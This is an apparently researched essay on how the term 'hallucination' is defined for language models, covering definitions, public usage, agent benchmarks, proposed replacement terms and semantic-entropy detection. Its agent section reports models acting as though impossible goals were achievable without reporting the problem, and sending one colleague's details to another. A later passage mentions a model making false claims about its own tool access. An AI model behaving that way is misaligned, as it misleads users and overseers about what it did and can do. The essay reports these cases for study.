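| The training data end in September 2023, and the user asks about the latest Games | Tokyo, 2021 | No | No |
| The user asks the same question | Cape Town | No | Yes, extrinsic |
| A supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they were according to it | Paris | Yes | Yes, intrinsic |

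One argument for this separation is that the two problems need different remedies. A model that abstains when its answer is uncertain will hallucinate less, but abstaining does not supply the missing facts. A model with old training data needs newer information to answer the Olympics question correctly, and retrieval can provide it.

The new meanings also make the labels harder to use. Bang and colleagues count content as intrinsic if it contradicts the input or "is not supported" by it, so their term covers much of what Maynez and colleagues called extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) tests for intrinsic hallucination partly with questions that the supplied passage cannot answer. A model that answers such a question with an outside fact would be hallucinating extrinsically under the 2020 definitions.

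### Training data as the reference

The *HalluLens* definition is hard to apply in practice. Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders search their training data, so outside researchers usually cannot check whether those data support an answer. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that extrinsic hallucinations are hard to verify because the relevant text "could be anywhere in the training data".

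Their answer is to test only questions for which they can make a reasonable guess about the training data:

- They assume that most advanced models have learned from Wikipedia, and generate questions from its pages. One asks who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. An answer that disagrees with the page counts as a hallucination.
- They invent names and check that nothing by that name exists, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. No training data should describe it, so a model that treats it as real is hallucinating.

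When given invented names, Llama-3.1-405B accepted the named thing as real 6.9% of the time, GPT-4o 42.3% and Mistral-7B 86.4%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends using Wikipedia, arguing that this turns an unstated assumption about training data into "a documented approximation".

The approximation is reasonable, but it loses much of the distinction it was meant to preserve. Bang and colleagues say an answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This addresses van Deemter's point that training data contain contradictions, but it also means a model can repeat a false rumour from a single web page without hallucinating. Under the Wikipedia test, the rumour would still be a hallucination if it conflicted with the relevant page.

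On most of these questions, then, a hallucination is also a factual error. Bang and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order on their Wikipedia questions as on SimpleQA, even though they classify SimpleQA as a test of factuality. A made-up description of *Penapis lusitanica* is both unsupported and false. The tests provide little evidence about the cases that best justify the definition, such as outdated facts and myths learned from the training data.

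Researchers can investigate those cases when they have access to training text. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched large, widely used collections of it for the sources of models' errors. They distinguished three types:

- In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the data but the model still got it wrong. This was often so when models gave US senators the wrong university.
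- In a Type B error, the data contained the false claim or the model took a fact out of context. Some software packages that do not exist appeared in the training text under exactly the names the models gave.
- In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

Ravichander and colleagues count all three as hallucinations. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a model is not hallucinating if it repeats a non-existent package name from its training data. That distinction may help a developer decide whether to correct the data or the training method, but it does not help a programmer who tries to install the package. A package name that nobody owns can also be a security risk.

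### One true date, several verdicts

The summary in test output (c) accurately reports the strike at the Eiffel Tower and adds that the tower opened in 1889. The date is undisputed, but whether adding it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition.

| Definition | Verdict on the date |
|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues: does the article support it? | Extrinsic hallucination, but true |
| Shuster and colleagues: is it factually incorrect? | Not a hallucination |
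| Huang and colleagues: does it contradict the facts, or is it impossible to verify? | Not a factuality hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues: is it consistent with the input and the training data? | Not extrinsic if the training data give the date, but intrinsic if the input must support every detail |

Huang and colleagues might still call the date a faithfulness hallucination if they count details missing from the context as "inconsistent" with it. Their only example of this kind, the summary about the Nile, contradicts its source, so it does not show whether they would count missing details. They also describe the older extrinsic type as output that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. An encyclopaedia confirms the date, so (c) would not be extrinsic in that sense, although it is a standard example under Maynez and colleagues' definition.

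Even within one test, whether a claim counts as a hallucination can depend on the task. For summaries, Ravichander and colleagues count all facts that the article does not support as hallucinations, "even if they are factually correct". For biographies, where the model receives only a name, they check its claims against outside knowledge. By these rules, the date is a hallucination in a summary of the strike article, but not in a reply to a user who asks about the tower without supplying the article.

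## Confident falsehoods from chat assistants

Someone who asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened, without supplying an article, mainly wants the right year. In public use, "hallucination" means giving a false answer to such a question as if it were true. Blog posts, company announcements and newspapers spread this sense between 2015 and 2023, but their definitions differed.

### From a blog post to the dictionary

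Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, described small neural networks that generated text one character at a time. One network, trained on Wikipedia, generated an imitation article that included a link to a Yahoo page. Karpathy wrote that the address "doesn't actually exist, the model just hallucinated it". The network was not translating or summarising, so it had no source text to misrepresent.

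Karpathy also uses the word more loosely in the same post. He trained another network on the files of an algebraic geometry book, and it produced pages that looked like mathematics. He captioned one sample "More hallucinated algebraic geometry". Here the word covers everything on the page, and he sounds more amused and admiring than critical.

By July 2021, the word was being used to criticize chatbots. Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) announced a chatbot that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Facebook AI wrote that older models "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". Some later accounts give the definition as "confident statements that are not true", but those words are not in the announcement. In the company's tests, the new chatbot reduced hallucinations from 9.1% to 3.0%.

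The announcement treats outdated knowledge as a separate fault from hallucination. For example, older models still placed the American football player Tom Brady with the New England Patriots after he had moved to Tampa Bay. A month later, InfoQ (2021) made the same distinction and described hallucination as "stating as fact things that are verifiably false". Under either description, though, the answer about Brady would also be a hallucination, because it is incorrect and the model states it as fact.

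On 15 November 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) published Galactica, a language model for scientific knowledge. Its output carried the warning "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The warning does not mention falsehood or confidence. In one case, Galactica cited a paper that did not exist and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Meta withdrew the model after two days of complaints about inaccurate and offensive output.

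OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and newspapers soon had to explain "hallucination" to a general audience. Grammarphobia's English-usage column *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* quotes a New York Times article of 10 January 2023. The newspaper wrote that a chatbot might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, and that "A.I. researchers call this generation of untruths 'hallucination.'" Some researchers did use the word that way, but Maynez and colleagues had also applied it to true information that a summary added to its source.

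The reader whose question prompted the column thought "lying" would be more accurate. The software developer Simon Willison also preferred blunt language. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (April 2023), he argued that warning new users mattered more than finding the correct term.

Newspapers used the word in a sense close to its oldest meaning in English. Grammarphobia traces the verb to the 16th century, when it meant to be mistaken or misled. A 1652 book against astrology describes forecasters who had "so often hallucinated" about natural events. The sense of perceiving something that is not there appeared around the same time, but the verb was not commonly used that way until much later.

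In March 2023 OpenAI tried to accommodate both the older research sense and the public one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines hallucination as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". This is nearly the definition in the survey by Ji and colleagues, except that they wrote "unfaithful" where OpenAI has "untruthful". A footnote then distinguishes two kinds:

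- In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to use only the information in a given context, and the model adds something that was not there.
- In an open-domain hallucination, the model "confidently provides false information about the world" when it is not working from a supplied text.

Only open-domain hallucinations have to be false, and only they have to be confident. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents a statistical argument that some of them are unavoidable. It finds no such argument for closed-domain hallucinations, since a developer who can check outputs against their source can discard the bad ones. OpenAI's results fit this, with GPT-4 scoring 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

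The Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023 and chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year. According to the entry, when an artificial intelligence hallucinates, "it produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023). The university's article adds that AI tools hallucinate "in a confident and sometimes believable manner", but the entry does not require confidence. A post on the dictionary's blog is narrower still, describing models that have "made something up" (Cambridge Dictionary, 2023).

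| Wording | Needs a source? | Must be false? | Must be confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, May 2015: an invented link | No | Yes, in this example | No |
| Facebook AI, July 2021 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The New York Times, January 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, March 2023: closed-domain | Yes | No | No |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, March 2023: open-domain | No | Yes | Yes |
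| Cambridge Dictionary entry, November 2023 | No | Yes | No |

The reference to a source had already disappeared in 2015, and nearly every later definition included falsehood. Writers agree less about confidence, perhaps because some treat it as typical of hallucinations and others as a requirement. "Produces false information" alone would also cover a chatbot that accurately summarises a false document or writes a story at a user's request.

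### What makes a false answer confident

"Confident" can describe the style of an answer, the absence of any expressed doubt, or the probabilities inside the model.

Style is the weakest of these tests because nearly all current output is fluent, as Kim and colleagues noted. Even Karpathy's small network produced a Yahoo address with the right parts in the right order.

Checking whether a model expressed doubt works better, and it can greatly change the results. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) asked two models for academic references and checked whether each one existed. The models sometimes labeled a reference as fictional, so the paper counted a nonexistent reference as a hallucination only if the model had presented it as real.

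| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional references, among all those generated | 39.05% | 23.12% |
| Fictional references that the model identified as such | 12.20% | 84.30% |
| Hallucinations, among references presented as real | 36.00% | 5.40% |

GPT-4 still invented a reference almost a quarter of the time. Its hallucination rate was much lower mainly because it usually admitted that the reference was invented. This is an improvement for readers, but anyone who needs a list of real papers still has to discard a large part of what GPT-4 provides.

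It can be unclear which claims a hedge covers. Galactica's warning applied to everything the model wrote. If such a general warning counts as a hedge, none of the model's falsehoods were confident. If it doesn't, an evaluator has to decide how close a hedge must be to the claim it qualifies. Even a hedge in the same sentence can cover the wrong detail, as when a chatbot writes "I may be wrong about the year, but she was born on 7 March" and has invented the day.

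Probability looks more objective, and it is what many engineers mean by confidence. Karpathy illustrates it with a network that is learning to spell "hello" from an alphabet of four letters. After seeing "h", the untrained network gives each possible next letter a score $s_i$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Applying the formula to Karpathy's scores gives these results:

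| Next letter | Score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.0 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| e (correct) | 2.2 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| l | −3.0 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| o | 4.1 | 83.7% | 97.6% |

The network assigns a high probability to a wrong letter. Halving the temperature raises that probability further without any additional training. A temperature near zero can also produce the kind of high-confidence loop described earlier. At that setting, one of Karpathy's networks, trained on essays about startups, endlessly repeated "that they were all the same thing that was a startup".

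The model also assigns these probabilities to particular wordings rather than to the facts they express. It might divide its probability among "opened in 1889", "has been open since 1889" and "welcomed its first visitors in 1889". Each wording could then have a low probability even if the model gave the same year every time.

Researchers often ask instead whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct:

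$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{probability}=p)=p$$

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The paper argues that such training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, so a model can make fewer false statements while its probabilities become a worse guide to which statements are false.

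OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 may not have measured confidence in any of these senses. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report that shows a 19-point gain on nine sets of factual questions. The score was the share of answers that agreed with ideal human responses. This is probably the result that OpenAI's report elsewhere calls a 19-point gain at avoiding open-domain hallucinations. If so, a hedged wrong answer could have counted against the model as much as a confident one, despite the word "confidently" in the footnote.

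### Citations, code and mistakes in reasoning

Invented citations fit the public sense of "hallucination", since the chatbot presents a nonexistent paper or court case as real. But researchers who study these citations do not always define hallucination by whether the text is false. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) uses the word for fabricated text that is not grounded in the training data.

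Models make similar errors when they write code. Willison wrote in 2025 that developers often complained of models inventing a method or an entire library, but considered these the least dangerous errors that a language model makes. Code that depends on a missing library usually fails as soon as someone runs it, whereas an invented citation can go unnoticed for years.

A false claim about software can also become true after a model generates it. In 2025 ChatGPT was telling people that the music service Soundslice could import guitar notation written in plain text. It could not, but so many users tried that the company added the feature. Steve Yegge, the developer of a tool called Beads, deliberately watched which commands AI agents tried to use and added them. By January 2026 nearly every guess was correct.

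"Hallucination" came to cover mistakes in reasoning more gradually. In March 2023 OpenAI still listed them separately, writing that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. Two months later, the company was also using "hallucination" for a model's logical mistakes. This considerably broadened the term, since a step in a calculation can be wrong without involving an invented fact.

OpenAI also uses the word broadly in its model documents from 2025. In the document for its o3 and o4-mini models, which Willison quotes, it writes of "inaccurate/hallucinated claims", as if the two were the same. In the one for deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, it describes "hallucination about access to specific external tools or native capabilities" in the text that the model writes while working towards an answer. Here the model is making false statements about itself.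 Liu and colleagues count only claims that the user can observe, so whether these statements meet their definition depends on how much of that text the product displays.

People disagree most about whether "hallucination" covers answers that accurately repeat a false source. In December 2024, Google's AI summary of search results gave a plot, directors and a release date for *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, an animated film that did not exist. The details came from a website where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels.

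When Willison called this a hallucination, readers objected that the model had summarised the pages it received, as it was meant to. Willison accepted that it was not a classic case but kept the word for the system as a whole, because Google was telling people something untrue. Both sides have a point, since the summary was largely faithful to its source but untrue, and the error came mostly from the choice of source.

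The digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield drew the opposite conclusion about a similar case in September 2025. Google's AI search had sometimes repeated online misinformation about a photograph. Caulfield did not consider these answers hallucinations, because the word originally meant claims made up out of nothing. Caulfield wrote that the word had become "nearly worthless" now that people used it for "any error or imperfect summary".

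Caulfield's history leaves out a good deal, since researchers had for years used "hallucination" to describe output that contradicted a supplied text. But the practical complaint is reasonable, because someone who learns that an answer was "a hallucination" cannot tell whether to look for a better source or to stop trusting the model's memory.

### Actions as hallucinations

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by clicking buttons, editing files or sending messages. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, extended the word from statements to actions. They define an agent's hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to one of the following:

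- its task instructions, for example by acting on an intention that the user never expressed;
- its interaction history, for example by repeating a step that it has already completed;
- what it can observe of its surroundings, for example by clicking a button that does not exist.

In their main example, an agent has to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson but uses an invalid command, so the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent continues as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's details to Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the invalid command to a lack of knowledge of how the software works, which makes it an ordinary wrong action. Sending the message is a hallucination because the screen showed whose conversation was open.

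They consider every hallucinated action wrong, but not every wrong action a hallucination. Another of their examples is hard to reconcile with the first claim. An agent asks a colleague called Huang Jie for the participants of a meeting, and Huang Jie asks which department organised it. The agent has no information about this. One model replied that it was the engineering department, while another asked the user. The researchers scored the first reply as a hallucination without needing to know who had organised the meeting, so a lucky guess would have received the same score. A reply can therefore count as a hallucination here without being false, although the public sense of the word requires falsehood.

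To test models under identical conditions, the researchers ran agents on workplace, web and programming tasks and saved the situation just before a likely error. They then gave each situation to a range of models and asked for the next action. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether each action was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. On a sample of 160, its scores matched human ones about 76% of the time.

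| Situation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a question that the agent cannot answer | 32.3% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| The screen has not changed as expected | 38.5% | 26.9% | 20.5% |
| The goal is impossible | 59.3% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 34.8% | 34.1% | 20.3% |
| The agent has been repeating an action | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
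| Feedback has pointed out an earlier error | 31.1% | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| A pop-up advertisement or notice appears | 0.0% | 2.1% | 15.0% |
| All situations | 33.9% | 30.8% | 29.0% |

The percentages are shares of actions that the judge scored as hallucinations. They do not show how often these models, all from 2024 and 2025, hallucinated in ordinary use, because the researchers selected moments when agents tend to fail. All three models did worst on impossible goals. If a user asked for a form field that was not on the page, a model would often act as though it were there instead of reporting the problem.

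Some of these situations have little to do with false information. An agent that keeps repeating a failed action resembles a looping translation, so the category again counts repetition as hallucination. An agent that clicks on a pop-up is responding to something that is on the screen. Liu and colleagues say an agent hallucinates only if its output implies a false claim, so they could class the click as a poor decision. They would agree with Zhang and colleagues that the message to Mike is a hallucination, because it implies that the open conversation is Mark's.

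Confidence has almost no role in this definition. A click cannot be hedged, although an agent can stop and ask.

### If everything is a hallucination

In December 2023 Karpathy returned to the subject, claiming much more broadly that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison 2023). He described a language model as a "dream machine". In his view, the prompt starts a dream, the training documents shape it, and the result is usually useful. People call the result a "hallucination" only when they judge it factually incorrect, although the model has done nothing unusual.

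In *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, Glassner gives the example of a chatbot that produces "Upright Harold" as the name of an apple, though no apple has that name. The chatbot chose those words the same way it chooses the names of real apples, by predicting what comes next. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* likewise argues that a model's correct answers are hallucinated too. It adds that so many are correct because human writing, even in novels, contains a great deal of truth, which affects the words a model puts together.

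This is a useful correction to the idea that a chatbot normally looks facts up and occasionally malfunctions. But people still need a word for the bad results, which is also the drawback of Pearson's similar argument about enlarged faces. Weather forecasters use the same calculations whether they turn out to be right or wrong about rain, and it is still worth counting the wrong forecasts.

The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy distinguished the language model from the assistant that a company builds around it. An assistant can retrieve documents, compare several answers to the same question or check its own work, and Karpathy considered its hallucinations a fault worth fixing. He also contrasted a language model, which is "100% dreaming", with a search engine, which is "0% dreaming" and can only return what already exists.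 Even if "hallucination" covers everything that a model generates, the word can still be used to distinguish generating text from retrieving it.

The claim that true and false answers arise in the same way is also only partly right. In both cases the model computes probabilities and picks a token, but the computation inside the model can differ. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that the company's Claude model had internal circuits that made it decline to answer by default. When Claude had enough information about a subject, other activity switched these circuits off. Some hallucinations occurred when these circuits were switched off by mistake, for example because Claude recognised a person's name but had little information about the person.

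*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* also found evidence that invented references can be identified without consulting any outside source. This would work only if a model behaved differently when giving invented references than when giving real ones. For at least some errors, then, the narrower sense of "hallucination" may describe a difference in the model's behaviour as well as a human judgement of its output. This sense would not cover a myth that the model has learned thoroughly from its training data, because the model may produce the myth just as it produces a fact.

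### The six outputs in the public sense

The Cambridge entry and the two kinds of hallucination in OpenAI's footnote give different verdicts on the six test outputs.

| Output | Cambridge Dictionary entry | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unrelated translation | Probably: it misinforms the reader about what the German says | Closed-domain, if translating means using only the source |
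| (b) Repeated "the ferry leaves" | No | Neither kind |
| (c) Summary with a true date added | No | Closed-domain, if the user asked for the article's content only |
| (d) Wrong birthday, flatly stated | Yes | Open-domain |
| (e) "I don't know" | No | Neither kind |
| (f) Missing penicillin allergy | No | Neither kind |

OpenAI's general definition might still cover (b), because that definition includes "nonsensical" content. The missing allergy in (f) could do more harm than any of the others, but the summary contains no false statement, so the public sense does not cover it.

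The wrong birthday in (d) is the standard public example, and both definitions include it. If the chatbot had written "possibly 7 March", only the dictionary definition would include it, because the date would still be false but the chatbot would not have stated it confidently.

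## Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit as replacements

The wrong birthday in output (d) is a hallucination by almost every definition that covers chatbots. Some critics agree that the error matters but object to calling it a hallucination, because they think the word should be reserved for human perception. They have proposed several replacements, including "confabulation", which now also has conflicting technical meanings.

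### The argument from perception

In steps, the argument runs:

1. A hallucination is a perception with no external stimulus, such as a voice that nobody else can hear.
2. A language model does not perceive anything.
3. So a language model cannot hallucinate, and the word misdescribes what went wrong.
4. The word also suggests that the model has a mind.
5. People who think of the model as having a mind may blame it for the error instead of the company that built it.

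In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue for the first three steps. They define perceiving as becoming consciously aware of a sensory input, and they see no evidence that any AI is conscious.

The first step is right about the modern clinical term. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) quotes a similar definition from Britain's National Health Service. But in the 17th century the English verb could also mean "to be mistaken", and giving a false birthday fits that meaning even if no perception is involved. The second step is hard to dispute for a model that handles only text. A captioning model, however, receives an image, so whether it perceives anything depends on whether perception requires consciousness.

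In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the word "hallucinate" makes a fault sound like a glitch in an emerging consciousness, which distracts people from causes such as poor training data. Marwala also thinks it lets developers avoid responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises a similar concern about policy documents, where the phrase "AI makes a decision" can obscure who chose the data and the thresholds.

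In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) connect the word to a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could show that it understood anything.

Bender and Inie object even to words for mental failures, because these can also oversell a machine. Saying that a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention. By the same reasoning, "hallucinate" may imply that a model normally sees the world as it is.

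### Dead metaphors and technical terms

One defence of "hallucination" is that it is a dead metaphor, like computer "memory" and "viruses", which make few users imagine a mind or an infection. Another is that a technical term need not match its origin. In physics, a person holding a heavy box motionless does no "work" on it, and nobody thinks physicists should find another word.

Berberette and colleagues prefer other terms, but concede that "hallucination" is misleading only "if taken too literally". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues agree that metaphors should be used with care, but think "hallucination" spread because it points to an important phenomenon.

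However, people outside engineering can still hear a metaphor in a term that engineers use without noticing one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that terms such as "hallucination" carry a narrow technical meaning and a human-like one at the same time, which they call "strategic polysemy". Their paper's abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026).

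The comparison with physics also assumes that the technical term has a settled definition, as "work" does. "Object hallucination", as CHAIR measures it, has one too, and a reader who knows that definition is unlikely to think that a captioning model sees things that aren't there. The chatbot sense has no settled definition, so a newcomer has little except the everyday meaning to rely on.

### Whether the wording changes what readers believe

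Critics of the word "hallucination" often state its effect on readers as fact. For instance, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) asserts that calling an error a "hallucination" subtly influences how people think about its cause and possible fixes.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested human-like wording in general. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same content in plainer terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

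Participants answered questions before and after reading. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they were. Other questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

The researchers then compared how probable the answers were if the wording had an effect and if it had none. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility, and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views of its effect on society became clearly more negative. This suggests that a single reading session could change opinions, even though human-like wording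 had little effect.

For language models alone, the evidence was weaker. It favoured no effect on how responsible people held developers, but was inconclusive about the AI system itself. Hou and colleagues also note that repeated exposure over months might have effects that one session doesn't.

Other results are mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which human-like descriptions did not affect trust, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument influences how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators.

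None of these studies tests the effect of the word "hallucination" on its own. In a direct test, two groups would read the same report of an invented court case, with the invention called a "hallucination" in one version and a "false statement" in the other, and then say who was to blame. Without such a test, the claim that the word protects companies is plausible but unproven. The first three steps of the argument don't depend on that claim.

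### Bullshit

Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* takes its title from a 2024 paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who use "bullshit" in the sense defined by another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter may say nothing false. But Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." An example is a student who hasn't done the reading and writes only to sound knowledgeable.

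Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it either has no intentions, and so does not intend to tell the truth, or aims to produce human-like text, which can be convincing without being true. They are less sure about the hard kind, but suggest that ChatGPT's function is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner.

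Hicks and colleagues answer the objection that a rock also has no intention of telling the truth by pointing out that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of statements. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* objects that Frankfurt's concept presupposes an agent capable of knowledge, which a language model is not. If that is right, "bullshit" has the same defect as "hallucination", since both words apply only to something with a mind.

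Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that a model can bullshit by answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On this view, whether "bullshit" fits depends on the system.

Even if "bullshit" is a fair description of ChatGPT's output, it is a poor replacement for "hallucination". Hicks and colleagues apply it to everything ChatGPT produces, so, like Karpathy's broad sense of "hallucination", it doesn't distinguish errors, such as a wrong birthday, from correct answers.

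They also argue that "hallucination" suggests the wrong remedy. If a model were misperceiving the world, the obvious solution would be to connect it to real sources, and they say that attempts to do this have not worked well. But retrieval greatly reduced factual errors in the conversations that Shuster and colleagues tested, so the remedy can work even if the metaphor is wrong.

### Fabrication and "undesirable output"

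Marwala suggests "data-driven fabrication", which draws attention to the data and the model's design. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The word fits an invented citation well and doesn't imply that the model perceives anything.

However, "fabrication" suggests a motive that "hallucination" does not, because people who fabricate evidence usually mean to deceive. "Fabrication" is also narrower. A summary that says a strike will last until Saturday, when the article says Thursday, misreports a detail rather than inventing an event. A model that repeats a myth from its training data has not fabricated anything. Huang and colleagues already use "fabrication" for only one kind of factual hallucination.

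Bender and Inie want to avoid all comparisons between AI and humans. They object even to saying that AI "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes", so they would presumably reject "fabrication" too. They replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output". In June 2026 they published a guide to talking about AI without human comparisons in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Glessmer (2026), summarising related work by Inie and colleagues, gives the example of writing "the students used ChatGPT" instead of "ChatGPT assisted students".

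"Undesirable output" doesn't imply that the model has a mind, but it covers far too much. It includes the endless loop in output (b), the missing allergy in (f), an insult and a correct recipe for a poison. It may even include the honest "I don't know" in (e), if that disappoints the user. Yet it might exclude the true date added in (c), which Maynez and colleagues count as a hallucination, because the user might welcome it.

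Bender and Inie also recommend describing what people use a system for, what goes into it and what comes out. For example, "The output included a citation to a paper that does not exist" is more precise than any of the proposed nouns. Such descriptions work well for reporting a single error, but counting errors still requires a category and a rule for what belongs in it.

### Confabulation in the clinical sense

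In psychiatry, confabulation means producing false details without recognising that they are false. It occurs in dementia and after some brain injuries, among other conditions. Smith and colleagues prefer this term because it describes generating an account from existing patterns and context, and because they think it does not imply conscious experience. They acknowledge that it is less widely known and less evocative than "hallucination".

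The objection that "hallucination" doesn't match the clinical condition also applies to "confabulation". Smith and colleagues also define confabulation as producing a "false memory", but *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that language models lack episodic memory, the memory of experienced events. It says that people and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Anyone who accepts "confabulation" because of that similarity in behaviour has less reason to reject "hallucination" on clinical grounds.

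Hicks and colleagues add that "confabulation" makes a false answer sound exceptional, as though the model filled a gap only when it was wrong.

Smith and colleagues say they don't mean to treat models as human, but their new metaphor evidently involves its own speculation about minds. They compare a language model to the left half of the brain working without the right, and human oversight to the missing half.

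Berberette and colleagues match model errors to six psychological terms, including confabulation. They use "source amnesia" for a case in which LLaMA-2 cited a nonexistent paper for its description of detritivores (animals that eat dead organic matter). A person with source amnesia remembers a fact but not where they learned it, so the term is a poor match for inventing a paper. Their definition of confabulation in models includes "the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt", but they say elsewhere that the outputs involve no intentionality.

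### Confabulation as an answer that varies

Farquhar and colleagues defined "confabulation" as a subset of hallucination in which the model's claims are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed that determines which tokens the model draws.

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the function of a protein called STARD10. Its answers were first that the protein inhibited one cell-signalling pathway, then that it affected the cell's internal skeleton, then that it regulated the exchange of genetic material. The reference answer was that it transports lipids. Farquhar and colleagues do not count errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception from its training data, as confabulations, because they think these have a different cause.

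Their measure, semantic entropy, estimates how much the meaning of an answer varies:

1. The program asks the model the same question repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The main tests used ten answers.
2. It groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do. A second language model makes this judgement.
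3. It estimates the probability of each group from the probabilities of the answers in it. If the model does not reveal these, the program uses the share of answers in each group.
4. It calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups.

For a question $x$ and groups of meanings $c$, the formula is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten mean different things, they form ten groups with probability 0.1 each, and the entropy is 2.30 (using natural logarithms). Grouping by meaning keeps differences in phrasing from being counted as uncertainty.

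Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems. Some of the questions come with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors to study when given them. The score below is the probability that a method gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

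| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

These scores cover all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The method's success also suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary.

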